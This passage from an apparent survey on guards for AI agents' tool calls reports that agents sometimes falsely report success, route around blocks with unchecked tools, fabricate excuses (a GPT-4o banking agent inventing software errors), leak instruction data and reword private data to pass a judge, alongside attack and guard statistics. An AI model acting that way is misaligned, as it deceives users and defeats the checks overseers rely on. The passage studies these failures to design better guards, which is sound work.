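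Blocking a call could plausibly steer the agent into a different attack, and Ray takes the new attacks as proof that it does, but some of them are probably noise. On these same 389 runs, the unguarded agent fell for 45 attacks the first time and 38 the second, with the same set-up. On the travel tasks, the lighter guard blocked no calls, yet successful attacks rose from eight to nine and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13. Comparing two runs of the unguarded agent pair by pair would show how many changes to expect by chance. The stricter guard's result of 34 against five is too lopsided to be noise alone.

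The judges' accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to these results. On the Slack examples, the judge Gemma-2-9B scored an attacker's instruction higher than a user's 84% of the time, while the 3B judge did so 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But in the live Slack runs, the 3B judge cut successful attacks from 25 to three, while Gemma made no significant difference. This is probably mainly because the 3B judge blocked 60% of calls, while Gemma blocked at most 3% at the thresholds Ray tried. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because they are based on only five attackers' instructions.

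Ray's paper doesn't state what his agent received in place of a blocked call, so we can't tell from the reruns whether a clear message would have led to better results.

### What agents do after a block

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, lists a dozen ways an agent may try to recover from a failed call, ranging from repeating it unchanged to abandoning the approach. After a block, these fall into a few groups, some more helpful to the user than others.

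The most useful response to a visible override is to correct the omission that triggered it. In the office example, the assistant requests the missing approval and then pays. The 3B model in Baheri and Wei's file-system experiment often corrected its omissions. Some agents in the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues did too, more often when the refusal included a reason.

Sometimes the agent can't supply what is missing and has to replan. If the manager is away, the assistant can pay the approved invoices and leave the florist's for tomorrow. Replanning matters most when a legitimate task contains a harmful part. If an invoice includes a planted instruction to email the salary list to a stranger, the agent should drop that step and still pay the invoice. The feedback-writing guards described below are meant to produce this behavior.

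An agent may also repeat the blocked call. The guard built by Sankar and colleagues blocked 983 calls when it gave bare refusals and 719 when it gave reasons, and they attribute the difference to fewer repeats. Repeating a blocked call does no direct harm, since the guard will block it again, but retrying after an unclear error is riskier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tools that carry out an action but return an error or nothing at all. Agents that retried without checking sometimes performed the action twice. A guard's message should therefore state that nothing happened, as in `blocked by guard: no money sent`, so that the agent doesn't think the payment may have gone through.

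The agent may also give up, which can be the right choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should refrain from acting, requires an agent to report the failure and state that it can't complete the task when a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative. The agent fails the test if it invents the missing information, or if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete.

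An agent that does either of these things falsely reports success. The office assistant might tell the manager it has paid the florist when the guard has blocked the payment. This can be worse than giving up, because nobody knows the invoice is still unpaid. *Verified Tool Calls* found false reports of success after unclear tool errors, but there is less evidence about how often agents make them after an explicit block.

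Finally, an agent may try to achieve the same effect another way. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a file scanner unavailable and uploads the file with a tool that skips the check.

### Invented reasons

An agent can also admit that it failed but lie about the reason. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, call this "constraint-evasive fabrication". They first noticed it in a test of a banking agent based on GPT-4o. The agent was supposed to help customers, but it was not allowed to mention its restrictions, admit to being an AI, or reveal billing data without a one-time password. When a user threatened that the connection would die, the agent answered three times with an invented software error that included a memory address. When the user then offered a password, it carried on as normal.

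The researchers used a guard that blocked the one step the customer needed, such as opening the billing page. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added instructions in stages, each increasing the pressure on the agent or ruling out another honest answer.

In the first 360 turns, the agent could still answer truthfully, and it invented nothing. But it revealed data from its instructions 62 times and dropped its assigned role 26 times, so it was avoiding lies partly by breaking other rules. The agent began fabricating after the researchers removed the data and forbade it to leave its role. In one case, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, but its instructions mentioned no billing module, only a screen with a loading symbol.

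The model fabricated in six of eight 60-turn sessions. The fabrication began between turns 11 and 32 and affected between one and 30 turns per session. Rodríguez and colleagues infer that the model prefers to give an honest answer, stalls if it can't, and fabricates as a last resort.

The results don't show how common this is. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The stages also built on one another, and the early ones permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at inventing excuses. So the fabrications that followed were less spontaneous than the paper suggests, although the model did make up the details itself.

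The researchers also tested whether correct billing data would stop the agent from fabricating, by supplying it partway through the conversation in six single trials. The agent used the data when it had not yet invented anything. After one invented excuse, it acknowledged the data but still blamed the system. In the four trials where it had already invented two or more excuses, it ignored the data. Six trials are too few to establish a threshold, but the results suggest that a guard should explain a block immediately, before the agent commits to another explanation.

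One agent in the study played a compliance officer, whose formal manner let it avoid answering without lying by saying "I am not authorised to comment". The researchers had overlooked this option. At the first stage where the agents in the other four roles fabricated, the compliance officer didn't. Developers can provide the same option deliberately. If the office guard blocks a payment for a confidential reason, the assistant's instructions should let it tell the florist that it can't make the payment today and can't discuss why. An assistant that has to be helpful, must not mention the guard and can't refer her to anyone else has no truthful answer to give.

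### Refusals with feedback

The guard can respond to a forbidden proposal with a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a safe action that it executes itself. Sankar and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of the first two, because they changed only the guard's message. Giving reasons raised overall task success from 68.9% to 70.9%. Success rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

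*ToolSafe* describes more elaborate feedback. Before each proposed call runs, its judge, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis of whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack and how safe the call is. A procedure called TS-Flow passes this analysis to the agent, which can then reconsider instead of having its run aborted. This reduced harmful calls by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. The feedback also increased the entropy of the agents' outputs, meaning they considered a wider range of next steps.

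*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* argues that an agent needs to know whether to change its plan or abandon the task. In its system, TRIAD, a judge called Tri-Guard chooses among three verdicts:

- *Proceed*: the call runs.
- *Update*: the agent reads the judge's feedback and proposes a revised plan, which the judge checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
- *Refuse*: the agent explains its refusal and the run ends.

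Once a revised call passes, the transcript keeps that call and its result but drops the rejected proposal and the judge's objection. The record is still accurate about the executed call, because the agent did choose it. But the agent can't use the objection later in the run, and may repeat the mistake.

The paper compared TRIAD with TS-Flow on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in the tools' replies. It also tested TRIAD with TS-Guard as the judge. The table shows averages in percent for three agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

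| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 82.8 | 31.9 | 3.7 |
| TS-Flow | 5.9 | 12.1 | 61.3 |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 4.2 | 14.8 | 73.1 |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 6.6 | 72.7 | 20.0 |

All three guarded systems stopped most attacks, but only the one using Tri-Guard did so without making the agents give up on most of their legitimate tasks. TRIAD's procedure alone wasn't enough, since it performed little better than TS-Flow when both used TS-Guard. The improvement must have come from Tri-Guard's verdicts, its wording or both, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

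The low task success with TS-Flow conflicts with the improvement reported in *ToolSafe*. That paper used different agents (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B), and the table comes from the developers of a competing system. The benefit of feedback also seems to depend on the agent. GPT-5.1 already completed 70.4% of these tasks without a guard, and Tri-Guard raised this only to 72.8%.

Letting the agent continue also gives an attack more chances to succeed. With GPT-5.1, 11.4% of attacks succeeded under Tri-Guard and 3.5% under TS-Guard, but the agent completed only 52.3% of its tasks under TS-Guard. A firm has to decide how many more successful attacks it will accept to get more work completed.

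### Recovery actions

A refusal is little use to an agent that has no time to think again, or for which stopping is dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* therefore trains a guard, called ReGuard, to take over. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. For the office's daily limit, the margin would be the amount that is left to spend. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that the run will ever reach if the guard acts as safely as possible:

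V(z) = max over policies of (min over t of ℓ(sₜ)).

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guard also learns Q(z, a), the corresponding value if the agent first takes action a. It executes the agent's proposed action if that action's Q is positive and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q.

The guard uses the same method as the water tank example, but with learned estimates instead of a proof. The situations with V ≥ 0 correspond to the winning region, and both methods account for what can happen after the next step. But the guard's estimates come from simulated runs and can be wrong. It detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

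The guard is a small language model with about 1 billion parameters. In a simulated driving task, it read text descriptions of a car's position and the obstacles ahead. When its recovery policy steered throughout, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guard that could read the simulator's exact state reached the goal in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, reached it in 39.5%. In a shopping task, the guard had to remove items until the cart cost less than 50 dollars. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o.

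When other language models were driving, ReGuard led to more successful runs than a guard that only stopped the car. The stopping guard had the fewest failures, but no more successes than driving without a guard. Its failure rate was low partly because the simulation ended when the guard intervened, whereas a real car would have kept rolling.

Adding a recovery policy to the stopping guard hardly helped, even though one of the policies tested reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start. The stopping guard had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was too late to steer away. ReGuard learns detection and recovery together, so it intervenes while its own recovery policy can still work. A guard that looked only one second ahead would fail in the water tank for the same reason.

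In another test, the guard could only give advice, and a language model playing the driver decided whether to follow it. ReGuard's advice raised the share of successful runs from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to warnings it found urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers had told the guard the correct manoeuvre, so this test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver, which a guard that executes the recovery action itself doesn't need to do.

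Recovery actions suit cases like the half-finished change of fire insurance, but to train a guard for them, the firm would need a simulator that includes price changes, insurers and absent managers. ReGuard's developers acknowledge that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many kinds of agent. For most office tasks, it is easier to explain the block and let the assistant find the remedy.

### Complying or searching for what passes

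Giving the agent reasons for an override is safe if the guard checks trusted records, but details of a judge's objection can help the agent find a wording that passes. Whether a reason helps or harms overall depends on how the agent uses it.

Suppose the judge has blocked an email because it contains private data. Depending on the message it gets back, the assistant may remove the data, reword them or give up. The judge accepts every email without private data, but it also lets through some in which the data were only reworded. The figures below are invented.

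| Message to the assistant | Removes the data | Rewords the data | Judge misses a reworded email | Blocked emails that end in a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 20% | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| The rule | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| The rule and the flagged phrase | 60% | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Naming the rule triples the number of clean emails and halves the leaks, because the assistant makes more honest attempts. Quoting the flagged phrase produces just as many clean emails but four times as many leaks, because the assistant can now reword that phrase. Both messages give a reason, so whether a reason helps depends on what it reveals and what the agent is trying to do.

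The experiments are consistent with this account but don't settle the question. Sankar and colleagues used a second language model to look for violations of the full written policy, including parts that their guard didn't enforce. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard, 5.6% with refusals that gave no reason and 6.5% with refusals that included one. The slightly higher rate with reasons may mean that some agents passed the guard's checks while breaking a rule it didn't enforce, but it may also be due to chance or to agents getting further with their tasks. The higher entropy in *ToolSafe* is also ambiguous, because an agent that considers more options can find additional loopholes as well as additional honest solutions.

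A firm can investigate this by checking the proposals that pass after an earlier block. If people or a second judge find more violations among them than among proposals that passed the first time, the assistant may be learning to satisfy the guard rather than the rule. The firm should run this check for each version of the message, because small changes in wording can have large effects. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models retry a timed-out call. The models could retry safely by reusing a key that lets the server recognise a repeated request, but they were also offered a second key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the second was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

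In Ray's terms, a new message can change Γ even if the judge and its threshold stay the same. So a firm that rewrites its refusals has changed its guard and needs to repeat the paired runs.
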